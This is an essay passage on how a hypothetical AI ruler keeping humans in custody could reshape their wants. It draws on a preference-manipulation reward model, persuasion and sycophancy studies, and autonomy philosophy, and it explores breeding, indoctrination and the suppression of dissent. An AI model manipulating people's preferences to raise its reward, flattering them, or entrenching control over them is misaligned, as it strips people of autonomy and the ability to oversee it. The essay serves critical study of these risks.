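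That would be hard in Dara's settlement. Chen and Yang could encourage students to read news that journalists outside China had already written, using commercial software that the government tolerated. Inside AI custody, there might be no outside news, and only the AI could point people to any that existed. Chen and Yang also influenced students by paying them to visit one particular newspaper, so the experiment doesn't show whether students recovered wants that censorship had suppressed or acquired new ones. The results are good evidence that the students' earlier indifference depended on what they had been able to read, but not that their later views were any more truly their own.

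### Schooling, and life after a regime ends

The Chinese state also tries to shape opinion through schools. Chen and Yang cite several studies which found that indoctrination or life under a particular regime had lasting effects on people's political attitudes. One of these, *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, examines a reform of Chinese school textbooks. Provinces introduced the new books in different years, so the researchers could compare students close in age who had used different books. The government had set out its aims for the new books in advance, and to a fair extent it achieved them. Students who had used the new books viewed China's governance more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. It was less clear that they behaved differently.

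This is probably the closest evidence for the Dara whose upbringing the AI arranged. It suggests that a ruler can shift young people's opinions in a planned direction through textbooks alone. But the reform only replaced one set of state-approved books with another, and the students still had parents, friends and an internet that was only partly censored. The study therefore cannot show how far opinions would move if a ruler chose every book, teacher and companion from birth. The effect could be much larger. Teaching may also alter some wants, such as the wish to go where one pleases, much less than it alters opinions about markets.

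More evidence about recovery comes from Germany, where a regime that had shaped people's lives for four decades disappeared. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared the views of East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and of the state providing for people, even after allowing for differences in economic circumstances. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The two groups' views were converging slowly, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

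"Recovery" may be the wrong word for this, because East Germans who wanted a generous welfare state were not obviously mistaken about their own interests, and West German opinion doesn't show what people want when nobody has influenced them. Still, the study is evidence that attitudes formed under a regime can long outlast it. If the AI vanished, the Dara whose schooling it arranged might go on thinking much as she does now, and attitudes might not change until her grandchildren's generation.

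Other wants can survive in the same people. When the border opened in November 1989, East Germans crossed it in huge numbers, 28 years after their government had built the Berlin Wall to keep them in. They had adapted to what the state provided but not, it seems, to being unable to leave. Many had relatives in the West or watched its television, and older people remembered travelling freely, so they could easily imagine life on the other side. People born several generations into AI custody would have none of these reminders.

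East Germans also joined a much larger society with established habits and institutions, and their views moved towards those of West Germans. If an AI had ruled everywhere and then lost power, Dara's grandchildren would have no free society to join. They would have to work out for themselves what else they might want, and none of these studies followed people who had to do that.

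## How an AI ruler could shape what its subjects want

The Chinese officials who rewrote school textbooks knew which opinions they wanted students to hold. An AI could change what people want without planning what they should want, just by trying to keep them satisfied. It can make a person more satisfied by giving her more of what she wants, or by getting her to want things that are easier to provide. If its only goal is her satisfaction, it will change what she wants whenever that takes less effort.

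### Why it can pay to change a want

Suppose the AI's score for each year is Dara's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for the resources it uses on her. At 16 she wants to travel. If the AI ignores this, her satisfaction is 60. If it lets her travel, her satisfaction rises to 90, but the penalty for keeping her safe and supplied on the road is 20, which leaves 70. It could also change her until she no longer wants to go. That takes effort and makes her unhappy for a year, when the score is 40, but from then on she is happy at home and the score is 90 every year.

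| Total score after | Ignore the wish | Let her travel | Change the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 years | 120 | 140 | 130 |
| 3 years | 180 | 210 | 220 |
| 14 years | 840 | 980 | 1,210 |

An AI that looked two years ahead would let Dara travel, but one that looked three or more years ahead would keep the gates shut and work on changing what she wants. It would gain nothing by this if travel were free, so the incentive applies to wants that are expensive to meet, or that the AI refuses to meet for some other reason. A wish to overrule the AI would be an obvious target. Changing Dara also lowers the AI's early scores here, mainly because it starts late. If it had brought her up never to think of travelling, it might have scored 90 from the beginning.

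*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of this problem. Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions, the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Since there is only one reward function, the person's preferences cannot change in this model. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times.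 The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the world.

In the paper's simplest example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a believer by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. From the third step on, the AI gets a higher total by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, although he would have objected at the start.

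Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change if the person's long-run average score would then be higher than the best the AI could achieve without it. An AI that expected to rule for centuries would be planning very far ahead. Making it short-sighted would not fully solve the problem, because some manipulation raises the score immediately. Clickbait gets a reader's attention now and loses their trust later, so a system has reason to avoid it only if it plans beyond the next click.

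### Earlier and later preferences

Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also fit a change that seems desirable, such as a child who hates piano lessons and is later glad of them. So we can't tell from the numbers alone which version of a person should judge.

In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant follows her first request, it overrides an adult's choice about what to eat. If only her later satisfaction counts, the assistant could ease her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find a serious drawback in each.

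| Preferences that count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | The AI may change her in any way she approves of afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | The AI may hold her to them after she has good reason to change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
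| Her current ones, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and some manipulation still pays |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the AI's actions worse than inaction | The AI may be able to do nothing |

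An AI that follows only the preferences a person started with can hold her to a choice she now regrets, even though it seems to have no reason to change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his AI encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because it still follows his original ambition. The strictest rule avoids this by letting the AI act only if no possible version of the person would object. Under that rule, however, the AI can only leave Bob alone.

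Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without settling such questions. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the AI already knows what each version of the person would want. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even when the AI knows this.

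The problem is harder for people born in AI custody. Several of the rules compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline can be hard to define, and advise particular caution when it is. If the AI had done nothing for Dara, she would have had no food or school and might not have survived, so we can hardly say what she would have wanted. Nor can we appeal to her original preferences. As a newborn she wanted milk and warmth, and even the wish to leave that she had at 16 formed inside the settlement. Only the first generation in custody had adult preferences from before the AI's rule.

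### Schools, companions and conversation

An AI that ran a settlement could begin shaping what people want by controlling what they know. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody calls the result "engineered contentment". The essay imagines an AI that keeps a small number of people to repair its machines if something like a severe solar flare disables them, though the writer thinks AI is much more likely to wipe humanity out.

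According to an essay by A. Nobody, an AI ruler would do better to make its subjects happy than to force them to obey. In this account, revolts start among people who believe an alternative is possible, and these are not necessarily the most oppressed. After a few generations of schooling by the AI, people would have no other way of life to compare with their own. They would fear losing the comforts the AI provided, and would police one another without being told to.

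The claim about revolts fits the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, in which people resisted restrictions that they might still escape. Otherwise, A. Nobody relies on analogies, citing East Germany and North Korea as societies that made behaviour very predictable through surveillance and social engineering, but conceding that suppressed discontent may have remained. People without an example of another life could probably still imagine one, since somebody had to be the first to think of every political idea. Rules can also give people ideas, as everyone in Dara's settlement can infer from a rule against leaving that there is somewhere else to go. A. Nobody compares the AI's settlement with the Garden of Eden, where God forbade a fruit that hung in plain view, and suggests that a careful AI would remove the fruit.

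The AI could also choose whom people spend time with. In Beijing, news of censored events passed only slowly between roommates, and an AI could slow it further by housing people who asked awkward questions with people who didn't. It could also supply AI companions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that AI can readily provide unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which few people can get from others. A child whose closest friend was an AI might take most of her ideas about a good life from it. She might also find other children tiresome by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar effect among people who use AI that flatters them.

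AI can be persuasive even without friendship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved them about 14 points further towards its side than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although the debaters had helped choose the questions, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes.

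The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

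Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

An AI ruler would have no human rivals to beat, so the important questions for Dara are how far it could change her mind and for how long. Two points is a small shift, but it came from one conversation, usually lasting about 14 minutes, and the AI could talk to Dara every day from infancy. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and they recommend studying this. Their participants were adult volunteers who talked to a stranger and then went back to their usual friends and news, which may partly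 explain why the effect faded. Dara would have nothing similar to go back to. However, a view about government policy is probably easier to change than a wish to have children.

### Breeding and direct alteration

An essay by A. Nobody considers the wish to have children the weakest point in engineered contentment. The urge is strong, and the essay argues that attempts to control reproduction, such as China's one-child policy, have repeatedly caused discontent. As one remedy, it suggests that the AI grant permission to have children as a reward for loyal service.

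This would amount to a breeding programme, even if the AI only meant to encourage good behaviour. Animal breeders estimate how much a trait will change in each generation by multiplying the share of its variation that parents pass on through their genes by how far the chosen parents are above the average. Suppose that this share is 40 per cent for contentment, and that the people the AI allows to have children are half a standard deviation more contented than average. Average contentment would then rise by 0.2 standard deviations in each generation, or one standard deviation after five generations (roughly 130 years). By then, about 84 per cent of people would be more contented than the average person had been at the start. These figures are invented, and selection in a real population would be less regular, but they suggest that mild favouritism could have a large effect within the time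 an AI might rule.

An AI might breed people selectively even if it did not fear a revolt. In a hypothetical example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI breeds people who have no musicality or never feel lonely. It might do this just because it has its own preferences about what people should be like, as dog breeders do about dogs. Loneliness resembles Dara's wish to travel, because the AI could relieve it by giving people company or eliminate it by breeding people who never feel it.

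An AI could also alter people directly. A. Nobody mentions drugs or genetic changes that weaken the desire to have children, but expects an AI to prefer schooling and culture because tampering with minds could damage people's ability to improvise, which makes them useful in an emergency. That reason would apply only to people the AI needed. If it kept people out of slight kindness, or because it liked their approval, it would lose little by making them worse at improvising. Current drugs are also imprecise. Some weaken broad drives such as appetite or sexual desire, but none removes a single wish, such as the wish to leave, without affecting anything else.

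### Shaping that no one intends

In all these examples an AI sets out to change people, or at least to reward them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people's wants might change even if nobody tries to change them. They treat beliefs, practices and stories as competing to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to pass them on. A custom that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which put a rough limit on the damage.

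If AIs produced, chose and passed on most of a society's culture, this limit would weaken. Ideas might spread because they were easy for AIs to understand or transmit, or because they held people's attention, whether or not they did people any good. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture has always shaped what people want. They note that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They worry that people would lose the ability to steer the process.

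The AI could shape what people in Dara's settlement want without having any policy on what they should want. Suppose it writes the children's stories and keeps the ones they ask to hear again. Some children might ask less often for stories about distant countries because those stories make them restless. After a century, there might be no such stories left. Dara would then have much the same childhood as if the AI had banned them.

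The two cases would differ if people began to talk about leaving. An AI that intended them to stay would notice and respond. An AI that only kept popular stories would supply more stories about distant countries if children began to enjoy them. Unintended shaping might therefore be easier to reverse, unless the AI was also trying to keep people satisfied. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI can have an incentive to change people's preferences without having any view about what they ought to want. It could learn by trial and error that some ways of treating people lead to higher scores.

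Kulveit and colleagues considered a whole civilisation in which many AIs and companies compete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might have time to learn to resist AI's influence, as they have partly learned to resist spam. This objection is weaker in AI custody, where the AI has already taken control and may have no competitors.

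Flattery by today's AI assistants is a mild case of unintended shaping. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

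In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Still, nearly half preferred an AI that did not flatter them. Dara could make such a choice only if the ruling AI offered it.

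These studies are about which AI people like, and someone can enjoy flattery without coming to want anything new. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deeper influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers used Claude itself to identify conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

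Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent. Some users kept asking the AI what to say to a partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of favourable ratings than average, but the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by expressing regret.

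Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in the December conversations of a user's value judgements being distorted, which is the kind of influence closest to changing what people want. This is weak evidence that it did not happen, because they could confirm a case only if the user noticed the change and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values had thoroughly changed might have nothing to regret. The study also looked at single conversations, so it could not detect the effects of months of use. And it set aside how much freedom people have. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. The Dara who studied life outside might therefore count as empowered, although she cannot leave.

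Everyone in these studies could stop talking to the AI, and the adults among them had formed most of their values before they used one. The studies can measure how far AI moves people from views they formed elsewhere, but Dara has no such views. Daily influence from birth might add up to far more than any of these effects, or it might level off early. Researchers could not ethically raise children under total control to find out, but an AI ruler could bring up 200 children on one set of stories and 200 on another, compare how many in each group later asked to leave, and use the more effective set for the next generation.

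## Telling contentment from fear and silence

An AI that counted how many people asked to leave would miss anyone who wanted to leave but was afraid to ask. Visitors to the American South before the Civil War faced the same problem. Enslaved people commonly told them that they were content, and defenders of slavery emphasized these statements. Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland and escaped in 1838, explained why enslaved people said this.

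### Douglass on contented slaves

In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), Douglass describes a planter, Colonel Lloyd, who owned so many people that he did not know them all by sight. Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man did not recognise him and said no. A few weeks later he was in chains, on his way to Georgia with a slave trader, and his family never saw him again. Slaveholders also sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought, and the slaves had a maxim that "a still tongue makes a wise head". Douglass says such punishment and spying were partly why slaves almost always said they were content and their masters were kind.

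Fear was only part of the explanation. Douglass could not remember ever calling his master unkind, and he did not think he had been lying, because he was comparing the man with other slaveholders nearby. Dara might likewise call the AI kind if she had heard that it was stricter in the next settlement. Her answer would be sincere, but it would not show whether she wanted the AI to rule her.

Douglass thought that a slave could be made content, but that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one." The slave had to see no inconsistency in slavery and feel that it was right. Better treatment did not achieve this. Whenever Douglass's own condition improved, he wanted freedom more and began to plan how to get it. The only time he nearly forgot about freedom was when he worked in a shipyard where he was in constant danger and could think of little but staying alive.

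This conflicts with A. Nobody's prediction that comfort would keep an AI's subjects quiet. Douglass was an unusual witness, however, because he had taught himself to read and knew that free states were a short journey away. A contented slave would also have been unlikely to escape and write a book about it. His account is better evidence that slaves had reason to hide their feelings than that hardly any of them were content. The Dara who studied life outside and prefers to stay is far from thoughtless, so if she is possible, Douglass's rule has exceptions.

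### Hidden dissent and missing grievances

The American political scientist James Scott built a general theory on testimony like this. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he calls what rulers and subjects say in front of each other the public transcript, and what each group says out of the other's hearing the hidden transcript. Slaves, serfs and low-caste labourers praised their masters in public, but among themselves they mocked them, told stories in which the weak outwit the strong, and prayed for a day of judgement. If Scott is right, contented subjects are rarer than rulers suppose, and rarer than philosophers suppose when they use the contented slave as a standard example.

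Scott also distinguishes between believing that an order is just and believing that it is inevitable. In what he calls the thick theory of false consciousness, rulers persuade their subjects that the order is just. He finds little evidence that they succeed. In the thin theory, rulers persuade their subjects only that the order cannot be changed. He finds this more plausible but still doubts it, because people who had never seen any other order could imagine their own reversed, with the masters serving the slaves.

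People who accept the official view can still revolt. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, quotes Scott's argument that ordinary people in revolutionary movements usually seek goals that make sense within the ruling ideology. A Dara who sincerely believed the AI cared for everyone might therefore be the first to protest if it let someone die.

*Thought Provokers*, a set of notes on Scott's books, observes that he draws examples from many places instead of studying one population closely. His examples show that hidden dissent has been widespread, but not what share of the people who submitted were dissenters. Scott also accepts, as an exception, that rulers might really win people over by isolating them from one another and watching them so closely that they had nowhere to talk freely. Few historical rulers came near this, but an AI that listened to every conversation could.

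The British social theorist Steven Lukes thinks the exception is much wider. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) distinguishes three ways of having power over people. One party can win an open dispute, keep a complaint from being discussed, or shape what people believe and want so that they have no complaint. In the last case there may be no hidden transcript to find. *Lukes on power*, a 2010 blog post, quotes his description of a "latent conflict" between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of people who may not be conscious of what their real interests are.

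Anyone could abuse this idea by claiming to know what other people really want. Lukes replies that such claims have to rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. He gives the example of low-caste Hindus, who might seem to have accepted their place, but many converted to religions that rejected caste when they had the chance. People in AI custody could get such a chance only from the AI.

Scott and Lukes could both be right about the same settlement. If Dara is pretending to be content, she has what Scott calls a hidden transcript, even if she shares it with nobody, but she has none if her contentment comes from the schooling the AI arranged.

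### How private opinions disappear from view

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people state a want or opinion they do not hold because the true one is risky to state. This goes further than self-censorship, because the person expresses false approval instead of only keeping quiet. In Kuran's account, she weighs the relief of speaking her mind against the harm it would bring her, which depends partly on how many others are speaking out.

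This makes discontent hard to see. Suppose ten people in Dara's settlement secretly want to leave. The first and second would each ask openly if one other person already had. The third needs two others to have asked, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody asks, and each of the ten may think she is the only one who wants to leave. If the first then becomes angry enough to ask alone, the second joins her, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have asked. A change in one person has taken the group from apparent contentment to unanimous protest. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents. An AI could prevent such a chain by dealing with the first person before the second heard about her.

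Kuran also argues that falsification changes what people privately think in the long run. If nobody dares to mention an idea, children don't hear it, and eventually nobody thinks of it. The first people in AI custody might hide their wishes from their children, to protect them or to stop them from repeating what they heard. The Dara who has never come across the idea of another life could then be content because her ancestors were afraid, though her contentment would still be genuine.

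### Asking without making people confess

Researchers in authoritarian countries have tried to measure preference falsification, but counting refusals to answer does not work well. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* argues that when honesty becomes riskier, people move towards the answer the regime prefers rather than saying "don't know" more often.

A list experiment lets people express an opinion without admitting to it. The researcher divides them at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy music", "I would rather work outdoors" and "I have quarrelled with a friend this year". The other group sees the same three and a sensitive one, "I am content to stay here". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which. Suppose the average is 2.10 in the first group and 2.75 in the second. Because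 the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the difference of 0.65 implies that 65 per cent of people are content to stay. If 90 per cent say so when asked directly, about 25 per cent may be pretending. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way.

The method doesn't protect people in the second group who would answer "none", because that answer reveals that they are not content. A frightened person might answer "one" instead. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* describes how this could have distorted a January 2015 study of support for Vladimir Putin, in which Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Among those whose list included Putin, about a third said exactly one. If all of these people really supported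 nobody on the list, Putin's support would have been about 45 per cent, though the researchers thought this very unlikely.

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) put his approval at around 80 per cent in its main estimate, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his approval ratings were largely sincere. When the researchers repeated the work in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), the gap had grown. This could have been a sign of growing fear, but they had also run placebo lists about people whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticising, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

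Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) ran similar experiments in China in 2020, using two online surveys of about 2,000 people each. The table gives some results from both countries.

| Support for | Survey | Asked directly | Estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | Russia, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro | Russia, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Alexei Navalny, opposition leader | Russia, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
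| Putin | Russia, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
| Brezhnev | Russia, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Xi Jinping | China, June 2020 | 94% | 65–70% |
| China's system of government | China, June 2020 | 86% | just over 50% |

Measured support for Brezhnev fell by as much as support for Putin when Russians said only how many leaders on a list they supported, not which ones. Frye and colleagues infer that people tend to undercount on longer lists, regardless of what the lists contain. Otherwise, Russians must have been as nervous about disowning Brezhnev, who died in 1982, as about disowning Putin, yet quite willing to admit supporting Navalny, who was in prison. They think it more likely that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, although they cannot be sure.

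This casts some doubt on the Chinese results too. Carter and colleagues conclude that people overstate their support for the Communist Party by more than 25 percentage points on average, and that even the list estimates may be too high because respondents worry about online surveillance. If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as the Russians did in 2021, that could account for most of the gap between the direct and list estimates. *Making the List*, by Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang, found a smaller gap, which Carter and colleagues put at between 5 and 14 points.

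One Chinese result is harder to explain by undercounting. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those who would not join a protest said fear of the consequences was the reason. The list estimate was nearly 40 per cent of all respondents, and undercounting should have lowered it. Careless answers could have raised it, because random errors pull every estimate towards the middle, but Carter and colleagues got much the same results after leaving out inattentive people. So fear probably keeps many Chinese citizens from protesting, though the exact share is uncertain.

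The most frightened people may also look the most contented. When asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities appeared more supportive of Xi than the Han majority did, but in the lists they were about 20 points less supportive. If the same were true under AI custody, the people who praised the AI most warmly might be those it had treated worst.

None of these methods detects the influence that worries Lukes. PONARS Eurasia notes that pro-government media might have shaped the opinions Russians sincerely gave. A perfect list experiment could identify the Dara who is pretending, but the other four would all agree that they were content to stay.

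### When the ruler sees every answer

A list experiment hides a person's opinion only from someone who does not know which of the other statements she agrees with. Suppose Dara sees all four statements and answers "two". An AI that has watched her all her life knows that she agrees with two of the harmless statements, because she enjoys music and has quarrelled with a friend this year, and disagrees with the third, because she would rather work indoors. It can work out that she is not content to stay. Carter and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that were difficult to check, but few statements about Dara would be difficult for the AI to check.

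In randomised response, another technique, each person tosses a coin in private. Everyone who gets heads says yes, and everyone who gets tails answers truthfully. If 70 per cent say yes to "I would like to leave", about 50 per cent of respondents said yes because of the coin. The other 20 per cent came from the half who got tails, so about 40 per cent of people want to leave. Nobody can tell whether a given yes was honest unless they saw the coin, but Dara could not safely assume that her toss was private in a settlement full of cameras.

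Promising to keep answers secret might not make people more willing to give them. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding them that the government could monitor them online made them about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions, while assuring them that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect. The reminder reduced responses by about six points among people who followed foreign media and one point among everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people have a clearer idea of what is dangerous to say. In Dara's settlement, the few people who had learned enough about life outside to compare it with their own might likewise be the most guarded, and therefore the hardest to survey.

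An observer could compare what people say before and after the surveillance fails. If an outage shut the AI down for a month and people began to talk about leaving, they had probably been pretending to be content. If they kept praising the AI, they might be sincere, or they might suspect that it was still listening and had staged the outage to test them, much as slaveholders sent spies among the people they enslaved.

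Karpa points out that censorship and rigged elections leave authoritarian governments unsure what their citizens think. An AI that could read people's intentions would know without surveys. If it punished discontented thoughts, pretending to be content would be useless, and people would have a strong reason to stop wanting to leave. Some might succeed, and would then resemble the Dara who gave up at 16. If it punished only open complaints, people could still fool their neighbours, but not the AI. Either way, outsiders would have to rely on the AI to report how many of its subjects were content, and it would have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

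The most useful evidence left would be what happened to people who complained. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Dara is content or discontented, and that she would certainly say she was content if she were. If 95 per cent of discontented people would say the same out of fear, hearing it from Dara raises the probability that she is content from 50 to only 51 per cent. If complaining were safe and only 20 per cent would pretend, it would rise to 83 per cent. Her answer is much stronger evidence in a settlement where some people openly ask to leave, are refused and suffer nothing else for it. An observer would need to follow those people for years to be confident that they had not been punished, and would also need to make sure that the AI had not prompted them to ask.

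## Whether the wants are autonomous, judged by how they were formed

An observer could be certain that Dara meant what she said and still not know whether her contentment was her own or just something the AI had produced in her. According to procedural theories of autonomy, the answer depends on how she became content and whether she endorses her contentment. The pretender is not content, so the question concerns only the other four.

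### Endorsing a want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* shaped the modern debate. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as stay in the settlement, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition is a wish that a certain desire be her will.

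Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. When he does, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase Rostbøll quotes. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is glad of his craving. If it faded, he would do whatever he had to to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Frankfurt thought the willing addict's will was not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but that he still took the drug of his own free will.

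A contented Dara resembles the willing addict. She would stay in any case, and she is glad that she wants to. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that a person may lack freedom of the will if her will matches her second-order volitions by "only a happy chance". Dara's will might not match hers by accident, but the match would not be her own doing. In later work, however, Frankfurt held that once a person identifies with a desire, it does not matter what caused her to identify with it.

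Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, thought that it did matter. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), which Colburn quotes, he defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. He adds a condition called procedural independence: the influences on a person's reflection must have improved her critical faculties and not subverted them, as hypnosis, coercive persuasion and subliminal messages do. Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of what separates such influences from good teaching, and one would need that account to judge an AI's school.

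Without a condition like this, endorsement is a poor test in AI custody, because whoever shaped the want may also have shaped the standards the person uses to judge it. Hyun (1999) concludes in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher and higher desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced those too. Pettigrew (2024) describes in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* how this could happen in stages. A gay man in a strict religious community comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone with that preference, and then to prefer being someone who prefers that. Each desire supports the one below it, but the same pressure produced them all.

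In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) considers a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. If she fully identifies with this preference, with no trace of rebellion, she is more autonomous by Frankfurt's test than a woman who does the same thing resentfully. Enoch thinks she is less autonomous. He notes that Frankfurt could reply that if nothing in her objects, there is no self left whose wishes she is violating. On this view, her self-starvation may be terrible, but it is no less autonomous than anything else she does. Enoch calls this picture especially depressing because it would mark oppression's "absolute victory".

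An AI might be able to shape wants and standards with the same lesson. A child who learns at school that restless people are selfish acquires a reason not to want to leave and a reason to disapprove of herself if she does want to. Friedman's obedient wife still disliked washing the dishes, which suggests that her upbringing had not fully worked. A more capable teacher might have left her with no such conflict. So in Dara's settlement, the people who lacked autonomy by Frankfurt's test would mainly be those whose schooling had partly failed.

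### Looking back at how a want arose

The philosopher John Christman started from Frankfurt and Dworkin but added the person's history, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, recounts. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman set in 1991. In substance, a person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
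2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

These conditions work well for the Dara who tried to leave at 16, if she is like the fox. Suppose that at 17 she had noticed that she was finding fault with the outside world only because she could not get there. Her present indifference is not autonomous if she would have resisted the change in her attitude, but it may be if she would have accepted it.

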